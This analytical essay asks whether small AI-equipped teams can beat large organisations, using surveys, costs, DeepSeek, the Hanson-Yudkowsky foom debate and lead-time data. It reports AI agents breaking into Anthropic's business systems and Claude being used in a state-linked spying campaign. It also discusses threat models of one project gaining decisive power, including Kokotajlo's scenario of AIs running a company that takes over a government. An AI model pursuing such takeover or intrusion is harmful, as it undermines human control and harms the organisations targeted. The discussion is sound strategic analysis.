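OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. This suggests they valued six people with agents about as much as ten without. That is a large gain, but far smaller than five people replacing thousands. The estimate may be too low. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Both figures are opinions from people who build AI, not measurements of what smaller teams produced.

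Using AI this heavily is expensive. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, a team of five would spend $3 million at the median rate and nearly $29 million at the higher rate. OpenAI can run its own models on its own hardware, but a small firm has to pay for its usage. If the best results keep coming from the heaviest use, projects could need fewer people but more capital, which would favour large organisations.

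People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

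Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that a single engineer at Anthropic asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a prototype that starts up on a laptop, with windows, file storage, a login screen and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. The agents worked together better than older studies of AI agents would suggest.

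Writing a basic operating system does not require thousands of people. Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux largely alone in 1991. Microsoft needs a large staff because Windows, unlike a prototype, has to work with an enormous range of devices, run old programs and receive security fixes for years. The engineer also worked for the company that owns the AI. Anyone with a paid subscription can use the same model, but that doesn't mean they can run 1,000 agents around the clock for eight days.

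### Security breaches

In cybersecurity, a few people can break into an organisation of almost any size, because they need to find only one weakness among everything the defender has to protect. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents took less than 12 hours, after Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days without success. The agents reached meeting transcripts, internal messages and information about salaries and job offers.

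The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and saw contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach its source code or the trained parameters of its models, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day its monitoring detected the activity. Inc. Russia, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with normal practice. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have done better.

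This is closer to a fair comparison than anything else here, since Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI in the world and a much younger company still got in. It is less clear how much the AI contributed, because the people and the agents were attempting different things. Cathedral's researchers had first targeted Anthropic's own software, while the agents got in through other companies' business software.

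Cathedral had raised $160 million, had a valuation of $1.4 billion and held contracts with three federal agencies, although an unnamed US official described it as "a bunch of kids". It gained very little power over Anthropic. It could embarrass the company, but Anthropic kept its models, closed the gap and carried on. A criminal group might have done more harm with the same access, but it could not have run Anthropic or built a competing model with what Cathedral found.

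CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reports that hackers in a 2025 spying campaign used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies, with little human involvement, and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. If so, a very large organisation was using AI to save labour, which is almost the opposite of a small group overtaking one, although people sometimes cite the campaign as another case of AI making a few attackers powerful. OpenAI now limits GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, to approved customers, so an established security team may have better AI than five unknown people do.

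### What a decisive study would look like

A better test could keep the four groups of the Procter & Gamble experiment but with a much larger difference in size. Suppose 200 businesses each need a new payroll system. Researchers could randomly assign each job to a team of five or to an established software firm with 500 employees, and randomly decide whether that supplier may use AI. Every supplier with AI would get the same model. After the system had run for a year, the business would rate it without knowing who built it, and the researchers would add up the full cost, including contractors and compute.

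The result would depend heavily on the budget. With equal budgets, the study would measure whether a small team uses money better than a large firm. In a second version, the large firm could spend whatever it liked, as it can in a real market. A small team that won only with equal budgets would be more efficient, but the large firm could still match it by spending more.

The large firms should also have had time to reorganise around AI. A firm that gave its staff AI last month might lose because its approval process still takes six weeks, which it could fix by the following year. The researchers could repeat the contest every six months and let the losers study the winners' work in between. If the five-person teams kept beating firms that had the same AI, more money and a chance to copy them, that would be strong evidence that size had become a handicap.

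Such a study would be expensive, and few large firms would volunteer to risk losing publicly to a five-person team. A cheaper study could use tax records to follow every company founded in a given year, including the failures, and compare them with older firms in the same industry that use AI just as heavily. It could not rule out that more talented founders choose to stay small, but it would at least include the teams that nobody writes about.

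## Whether understanding a technology can make up for a lack of money

Buying AI gives a team no better tools than its rivals can buy. The team could be in a stronger position if it built AI and only it knew how to make a machine intelligent. A richer rival could then spend ten times as much and still fail, because it wouldn't know what to spend the money on.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate was largely about whether this could happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and the transcript of a second debate in 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an intelligence explosion in which a single AI, perhaps within weeks, leaves everything else on earth far behind.

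### A firm whose tools improve its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. Engineers use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes those tools help improve the first ones in turn. Better computers, for example, help engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. UberTool finds a set of tools that are unusually good at improving each other and spends millions of dollars improving them. It sells very little and keeps the best versions for its own developers. When it enters the market, its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of success.

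The answer depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose better tools raise the developers' output by 10 per cent, and each gain leads to another half as large. The total gain levels off at 20 per cent. If each gain is 90 per cent as large as the last, the total levels off at 100 per cent. If each is 110 per cent as large, growth continues until UberTool runs out of ideas, materials or customers. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the debate, Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding a little more can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

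He also asked what would happen to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, if the chip researchers were programs running on the chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of chips every two years. Researchers who run twice as fast need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. All the doublings would happen within four years of the start, unless physical limits or a shortage of factories slow progress. If y is the research time that the programs experience, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at time C.

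Hanson replied that anyone can model infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving everything else out. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, along with diminishing returns that hold them back, and have usually grown at a steady exponential rate.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people understood so well where computing was going, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The failure fits two explanations. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because a useful tool also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and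 users. Yudkowsky thought the loop of tools improving tools was too weak, since Engelbart's inventions did not make his engineers much faster at inventing the next ones.

### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Yudkowsky expected a small team in a basement to find a few new insights, combine them with published research and build an AI that could redesign itself. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights were missing. Much of his evidence came from the human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Four chimpanzees can't do what one person can, so a modest change in design may make an enormous difference. Neurons also fire only about 100 times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran through two billion cycles. He concluded that computers were already fast enough but people did not know how to use them, and that whoever worked it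 out would get the benefit all at once.

Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making an AI twice as effective, would improve it about a millionfold. He thought this was far too little, because an AI that began well below human level would have to improve by a factor of more than 10^20 to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky started with a more advanced AI, one that people had already spent years improving. He thought a further gain of between a hundredfold and a millionfold would let it design molecular machines, and that more gains would follow. If so, Hanson's twenty insights might provide most of the improvement needed.

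Hanson also thought that a capable mind consists mostly of content (the knowledge, routines and strategies it has accumulated) and that its architecture, or overall design, matters much less. A planner could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for what is already in it. If AI projects share designs and content, the whole field may advance very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad that someone was working on it.

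### Which predictions have held

About fifteen years after the debate began, a blogger reviewed the two men's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The table lists the main ones.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Blogger's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI programs or digital copies of human brains? | AI programs | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
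| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| How much does compute matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Unclear |

The blogger thought Hanson had done slightly better overall. That score depends on which predictions the blogger picked from 700 pages, having only skimmed some of them. The blogger also openly favours Hanson's method of relying on ideas that have already made successful predictions. Some readers disagreed with the verdicts. One pointed out that two language models still had no good way to exchange what they had learned. Another thought Yudkowsky had clearly been right to expect very general AI designs, and Hanson had clearly been right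 about the importance of compute, capital and large projects.

For a small team, Yudkowsky's most important prediction is the one about compute. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. But the modern boom in AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system that made an old method work much better by running a larger network on graphics chips. Over the next eight years, the compute that researchers put into training runs doubled about every six months, which comes to a 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky has since blamed this on the limits of the researchers rather than on any basic fact about computing. He could be right, because researchers may have reached capable AI by spending heavily even if there was a cheaper way.

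In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute was raising money to build a self-improving AI, but it never built one. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, an essay from 2013, questioned why anyone would expect such a small group to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. It argues that people give lone geniuses too much credit. Einstein, for example, supplied the equation behind the atomic bomb, but it took the Manhattan Project to build one. Yudkowsky thought AI needed a few bright researchers with the freedom to think, and that adding people or computers would not help much. One reader of the essay suspected that the easiest route was to use more people and computing power without any deep insight, which is closer to what happened.

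### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was a small team, but it was never poor. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) explains that the founders wanted an alternative to Google DeepMind because they feared that a single technology giant would monopolise AI.

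In 2017 OpenAI executives had the same fear about Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, who they worried "could become a dictator". PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes an email about negotiations in which two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence.

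But they also needed far more money than they had. Musk put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In a 2018 email quoted by O'Brien (2026), he warned his co-founders that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough."

OpenAI understood early how much the transformer, a simple design that Google researchers had published in 2017, would improve as it was made bigger. OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word in ordinary text, and went from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, in GPT-2 (2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020). Between the two models, a team that included Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic measured how prediction error fell as they added compute. It fell smoothly, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, so OpenAI could estimate how well a much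 larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

Google had invented the design and owned more chips, so it could have made this bet first. It trained large language models but did not concentrate on them to the same degree until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A likely reason is that Google had a very profitable search business and many other research projects, while a small laboratory could stake everything on one idea.

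The idea made money more important, because anyone who believed the curve knew roughly what another billion dollars would buy. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. This was hard to reconcile with the founders' original fear, since people who supply billions usually want some control.

Anthropic started smaller but also went on to raise very large sums. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that a group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 over safety concerns and quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. It has also committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in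 market debut* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that its seven founders together own about 10 per cent.

A breakaway group did overtake many richer firms, but its founders had learned much of what they knew at OpenAI, from experiments that OpenAI paid for. A group with little money could not have measured that curve, because doing so required training many models, some of them large.

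### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better example of skill substituting for money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). DeepSeek had serious backing from the start, as High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but US export controls denied it access to the best new chips. It trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips.

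DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours, according to its December 2024 technical report. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which many people took to be the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek says in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the hardware. If each chip cost $30,000, the chips alone would have cost about $60 million. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, at about $294,000, but R1 started from V3 and would have cost far more without it.

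The saving was still large. Meta had used about 30.8 million H100 chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly similar ability from July 2024. One design choice accounts for most of the difference. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each fragment of text to a few specialised parts and uses only 37 billion at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every fragment, about 11 times as many. The two models trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek's engineers also used less precise arithmetic and wrote software to work around the slow connections between their chips.

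Google researchers used specialised parts in a very large model in 2017, years before DeepSeek did. DeepSeek was unusually good at making the idea work, through many small refinements, which fits Hanson's account of progress better than Yudkowsky's. The comparison with Llama may also overstate DeepSeek's achievement, because American companies that publish less than Meta could already have been making similar savings.

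By 2026 DeepSeek was raising outside money too, which Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026) calls a reversal of its earlier policy. An analyst quoted there thought that DeepSeek had no reason to match its American rivals' budgets while it could not buy the best American chips, so its low spending may not have been entirely a choice. The $7.4 billion was far less than the $65 billion that Anthropic had raised the month before. The Straits Times reported in November that DeepSeek had recently raised about 100 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion), at an implied value of $86 billion.

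The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April, runs on Huawei chips. This shows that DeepSeek can serve customers without American hardware, but not which chips it used for training. The V4 Pro version sells for about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5's output, though DeepSeek's costs may not be as low as its prices.

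Liang also avoided the problem that had divided OpenAI's founders. In the June round, all investors except a state-backed fund had to accept shares without voting rights and wait five years before selling them. He still owned about two-thirds of the company in November. A founder with enough money and a good enough reputation can apparently raise billions without giving up control, an outcome Brockman and Sutskever had wanted to rule out.

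### Replacing money and attracting it

Understanding the technology helped two small companies in different ways. DeepSeek's efficiency let it do the same work with less compute, while OpenAI's discovery about scale gave investors a reason to pay for more of it.

Suppose a small company has $10 million of compute and its rival has $1 billion. The small company finds a method that gets ten times as much out of every dollar. It can now do what would once have cost $100 million, which is still a tenth of what the rival can do. If the rival learns the method, it can do what would once have cost $10 billion, and the small company is a hundred times behind again. To get ahead, the small company needs a method that gets more than a hundred times as much out of every dollar, and it has to keep that method to itself.

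The small company could also choose a task where extra compute soon stops helping. If $50 million of the old kind of compute is enough to make a good translation service, the small company can now make one, and its rival gains little from having more compute. This kind of insight therefore helps a small company enter a market more than it helps it reach the frontier.

A small company with an insight can reach the frontier by showing investors what its method can do and raising the other $990 million from them. By the time it gets there, however, it has thousands of staff, enormous bills and investors who own most of it.

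### Whether a cheap method could bring the tiny team back

No company at the frontier in 2026 looks like the team in Yudkowsky's basement. OpenAI and Anthropic show that a few dozen people with good judgement can get ahead of much richer firms while experiments are still fairly cheap, but both companies relied on huge amounts of capital to stay ahead.

*Foom & Doom 1* is a recent defence of the original picture. It predicts that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never be able to found and run a large company without human help, and that a learning method closer to the brain's will replace them. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is made of about 100 million similar units, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets with that one design. On this view, a single gaming graphics card might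 be enough to train a human-level AI. Getting from the first impressive results to an AI far beyond people might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years.

The brain shows that a very efficient learning method is possible, but not that ten people can find it. A child also needs about two decades of learning from other people, and what the child learns is the kind of content Hanson had in mind. The author describes the hardware figure as a guess based on opinions about how the brain works. Since the essay appeared, language models have also become able to complete much longer tasks on their own, which weakens its premise but does not refute it.

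The essay argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it, because some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, arrive much later than they could have. It also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was then unsolved and, for all anyone knew, had an elegant answer. AI helped prove it in November 2026. That is a bad sign for the tiny team, because the companies with the most capable AI can also use it to look for better learning methods.

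Other groups could also afford a cheap method. The essay predicts that tens of thousands of people and groups could train such an AI once the method was known. A large company might ignore the method at first because it had spent so much on another approach. But if one graphics card is enough to train a human-level AI, a company with a million better chips could run more than a million such AIs as soon as it adopted the method. The ten people would have to do something decisive before then.

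## How long a lead in AI can be kept

A small group with a better method might stay ahead for only a few months. That could be enough to gain a decisive advantage if AI sped up everything else too, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019).

In a soft takeoff, AI speeds up progress gradually and in many places at once. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who shared this view often thought it ruled out world domination by any one project, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but disagreed that it ruled out domination by one project.

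### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo started with countries at different stages of industrialisation. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. Germany's tanks might have run out of fuel first, though, because the world of 1910 produced far less oil. No great power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but he thought one that did could have conquered them.

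If progress runs ten times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 used to. If it runs a hundred times faster, the same change takes just under four months. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies.

A project can get that far ahead while making fewer discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish each one or keep it secret. Every project can use all the published ideas plus its own secrets. Suppose ten companies each find 10 ideas a year and publish half of them, while an eleventh finds 12 and publishes none. After five years, 250 ideas have been published. The secretive company has made only 11 per cent of the discoveries, but it can use 310 ideas, while each of the others can use 275. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the lead grows even faster.

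To keep its lead, the company would have to keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that would change slowly. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company. He also pointed out that AI companies could go for years without making a profit. Overall, he thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a soft takeoff would give some project a decisive strategic advantage.

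His example of how this might happen contains an arithmetic slip. The leading company starts a year ahead, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, and he compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to match the 30 years he started from.

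### Why a growing lead can buy less time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused an idea lead (the number of discoveries that rivals lack) with a clock-time lead (the time rivals need to catch up).

Suppose a company has 90 secret ideas and its rivals find 30 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If AI then lets the rivals find 300 a year, they need only about four months. The company's lead in time can shrink even if its lead in ideas grows. If it finds 330 ideas a year, it will be 150 ideas ahead after two years, but its rivals could close that gap in six months.

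Faster progress therefore doesn't make a decisive lead easier to get. A 30-year lead at the old pace of 30 ideas a year was 900 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at ten times that pace. A company 90 ideas ahead is as far from the second as it was from the first. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

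How long a lead lasts depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks greatly.

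He still thought a company might get a decisive lead if it did a large share of the research itself. He guessed that doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough, but he gave no calculation for this figure.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think a company could do it. A company has to buy chips, energy and equipment from everyone else, and if it keeps its inventions off the market, it has less money for these purchases than competitors that sell theirs. Having more compute than all its rivals combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, and only something like a coalition of states has that much.

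Frontier AI companies avoid part of this problem by selling access to a model without revealing how they made it. But Kokotajlo thought a great power would have needed a 30-year lead, and a company with the same technical lead would have far fewer people and factories to use it with.

Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by technology and perhaps some underhand dealing, rather than going to war with it. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company. His reply answers Christiano's point about size, but the company would need political access and people willing to cooperate, which a technical lead does not guarantee.

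### What an intelligence explosion would change

Kokotajlo's original argument could still hold if an intelligence explosion moved most progress inside one project. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival when its AI starts doing most of its research and makes that research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, so it stays six months behind in time but five years behind in progress measured at the old pace. If research became a hundred times faster, the same six months would amount to 50 years of progress.

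A rival cannot use what the leader's AI discovers unless the discoveries leak, so they speed up only the leader's progress. If progress keeps accelerating, a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability.

Several things would limit how much AI could speed up AI research, and the most immediate is probably the need for experiments. If researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code and the other half waiting for training runs, an AI that does the first half ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. More chips would shorten the wait, but building chip factories takes years. Good ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

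Estimated speed-ups from AI are still modest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. At 1.9 times, a six-month lead contains about eleven months of progress at the old pace. Rivals have AI too, so Anthropic's speed relative to theirs has probably changed less.

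### How long leads last in practice

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty statistically, by comparing models that took some of the same tests. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, with no maximum. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 14-point gap between two models equals roughly one year of progress.

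GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Kokotajlo's correction would lead us to expect this, because the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a ten-point lead then amounted to about half as much time. More companies were also spending heavily by then, which would shorten leads even without faster progress.

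Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record index score of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Anthropic released the model on 9 November, and by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. On a different index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), the OpenAI model came second.

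OpenAI must have been developing its model long before Fable 5.2 came out, rather than doing four months of work in eight days. The gap between released models therefore briefly made Anthropic's lead look longer than it was. OpenAI didn't have to copy anything either, because companies that follow similar research plans with similar budgets will often reach similar results at about the same time.

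Open-weight models show how far behind the public is when it no longer depends on the leading companies. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Britain's AI Security Institute compared hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent estimates.

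| Ability | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The four-month estimate is probably too low for general ability. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to outscore the older model, rather than score too close to it to tell them apart. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Developers may also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the delay at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

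It is less clear whether open-weight models are catching up. The gap in hacking skills had narrowed by mid-2026 from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found through most of 2025. But the open-weight models AISI tested had matched closed models from before the large jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

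These comparisons all leave out models that companies use but have not released. Companies rarely disclose when they started using a model internally, so the delay before release is known only from examples. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026. The first publicly available model of that class, Fable 5, came out in June, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. In November, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic already had an internal model somewhat ahead of the one behind Fable 5.2. If the usual delay is two to four months and open-weight models trail released ones by six months, open-weight models are eight to ten months behind the best models in use.

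### How rivals catch up

Discoveries spread most easily through published research, as the transformer did from Google to OpenAI. Leading companies now keep more of their methods secret, but rivals can still learn from a product that an approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them, and DeepSeek had one of its own by January 2025.

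Researchers also take what they know to new employers, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A departing researcher may not legally take documents but will remember which approaches worked and which failed, so the new employer can avoid repeating the failed experiments.

A company can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch, but the company has to wait until it can use the rival's model, so distillation alone is better for following a leader closely than for overtaking it.

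Leaders can make distillation harder. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 has filters for requests that look like attempts at distillation and for some dangerous subjects. When a filter catches a request, an older model answers instead. A company could stop distillation entirely by never releasing its best model, but it would lose the income that pays for the next one.

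Theft can transfer a whole model at once. All the parameters of DeepSeek's V3 would fit on an ordinary hard drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model and people who could improve it. Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took four more years to build a bomb. If progress is very fast, a stolen model could be out of date before the thief has learned to build a better one.

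### Whether cheap models eventually catch up

Rivals that can't copy the leader might still catch up because of diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that extra compute improves a model less and less, while better chips and methods let a fixed budget train a better model every year (they call models trained on small budgets "meek").

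Their model measures performance by loss, which shows how badly an AI predicts the next fragment of text. Lower is better:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, which counts a better training method as if it were extra hardware. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The second term, the avoidable loss, halves each time C grows about 90-fold.

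One developer spends $1,000 on training every year. Chips get 1.4 times better for the money each year and methods 2.8 times better, so the developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold. A frontier company benefits from the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year, so its compute grows 14-fold. If both start with $1,000, the difference in their losses after t years is:

gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

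| Years | Frontier budget | Avoidable loss, $1,000 model | Avoidable loss, frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | about $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the frontier company keeps increasing its spending. With an older estimate of how compute affects loss, the gap is widest after about ten years.

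The cheap developer does not get any closer in time, however. In this model it needs 1.9 years to make the progress that the frontier company makes in one. After ten years, it is still more than nine years away from the frontier company's current level. The gap in loss closes because those nine years of progress make less and less difference. (The frontier company also can't keep this up, because by the twentieth year it would be spending over $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year.)

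Evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models with the best of those that cost between 50 cents and $1 to process a million fragments of text, and found that the gap on a test of academic knowledge had narrowed sharply. When they compared models by size instead, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed to be steady or growing.

Secrecy would also delay the low-budget developer. The model assumes that everyone gets the same improvements in training methods, but if secrecy halved this developer's annual improvement from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold, its avoidable loss after ten years would be about 0.30 instead of 0.10. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that low-budget models would still catch up eventually on any test with a maximum score, as long as some progress is shared.

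### When a small gap still decides the outcome

A small difference in loss can lead to a large difference in success rates on long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues use a formula in which a model's chance of getting T fragments right in a row is e^(−T × avoidable loss), if its mistakes are independent. In the tenth year of the table, the $1,000 model gets a 10-fragment answer right 36 per cent of the time and the frontier model 87 per cent. With 100 fragments, the frontier model succeeds about a quarter of the time and the $1,000 model almost never.

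Whether cheap models catch up depends on what we measure. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and another on 0.1 per cent. On a single step, the difference hardly matters if someone checks each step anyway. But the first model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 70 steps without a mistake, and the second has the same chance on a task of about 700. Scores with an upper limit converge in the long run, but measures such as task length can keep growing, and the frontier company's advantage can grow with them.

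Contests are another exception, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. A runner who is 1 per cent faster than everyone else may win every race. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage over the phone against human players, but the supercomputer could still beat the phone. If a government gives its whole contract to the supplier with the best model, the second-best supplier gets nothing, however close it is. Power over others often depends on contests like these, so cheap models could become good enough for nearly all ordinary work and still leave their owners vulnerable to whoever has the best model.

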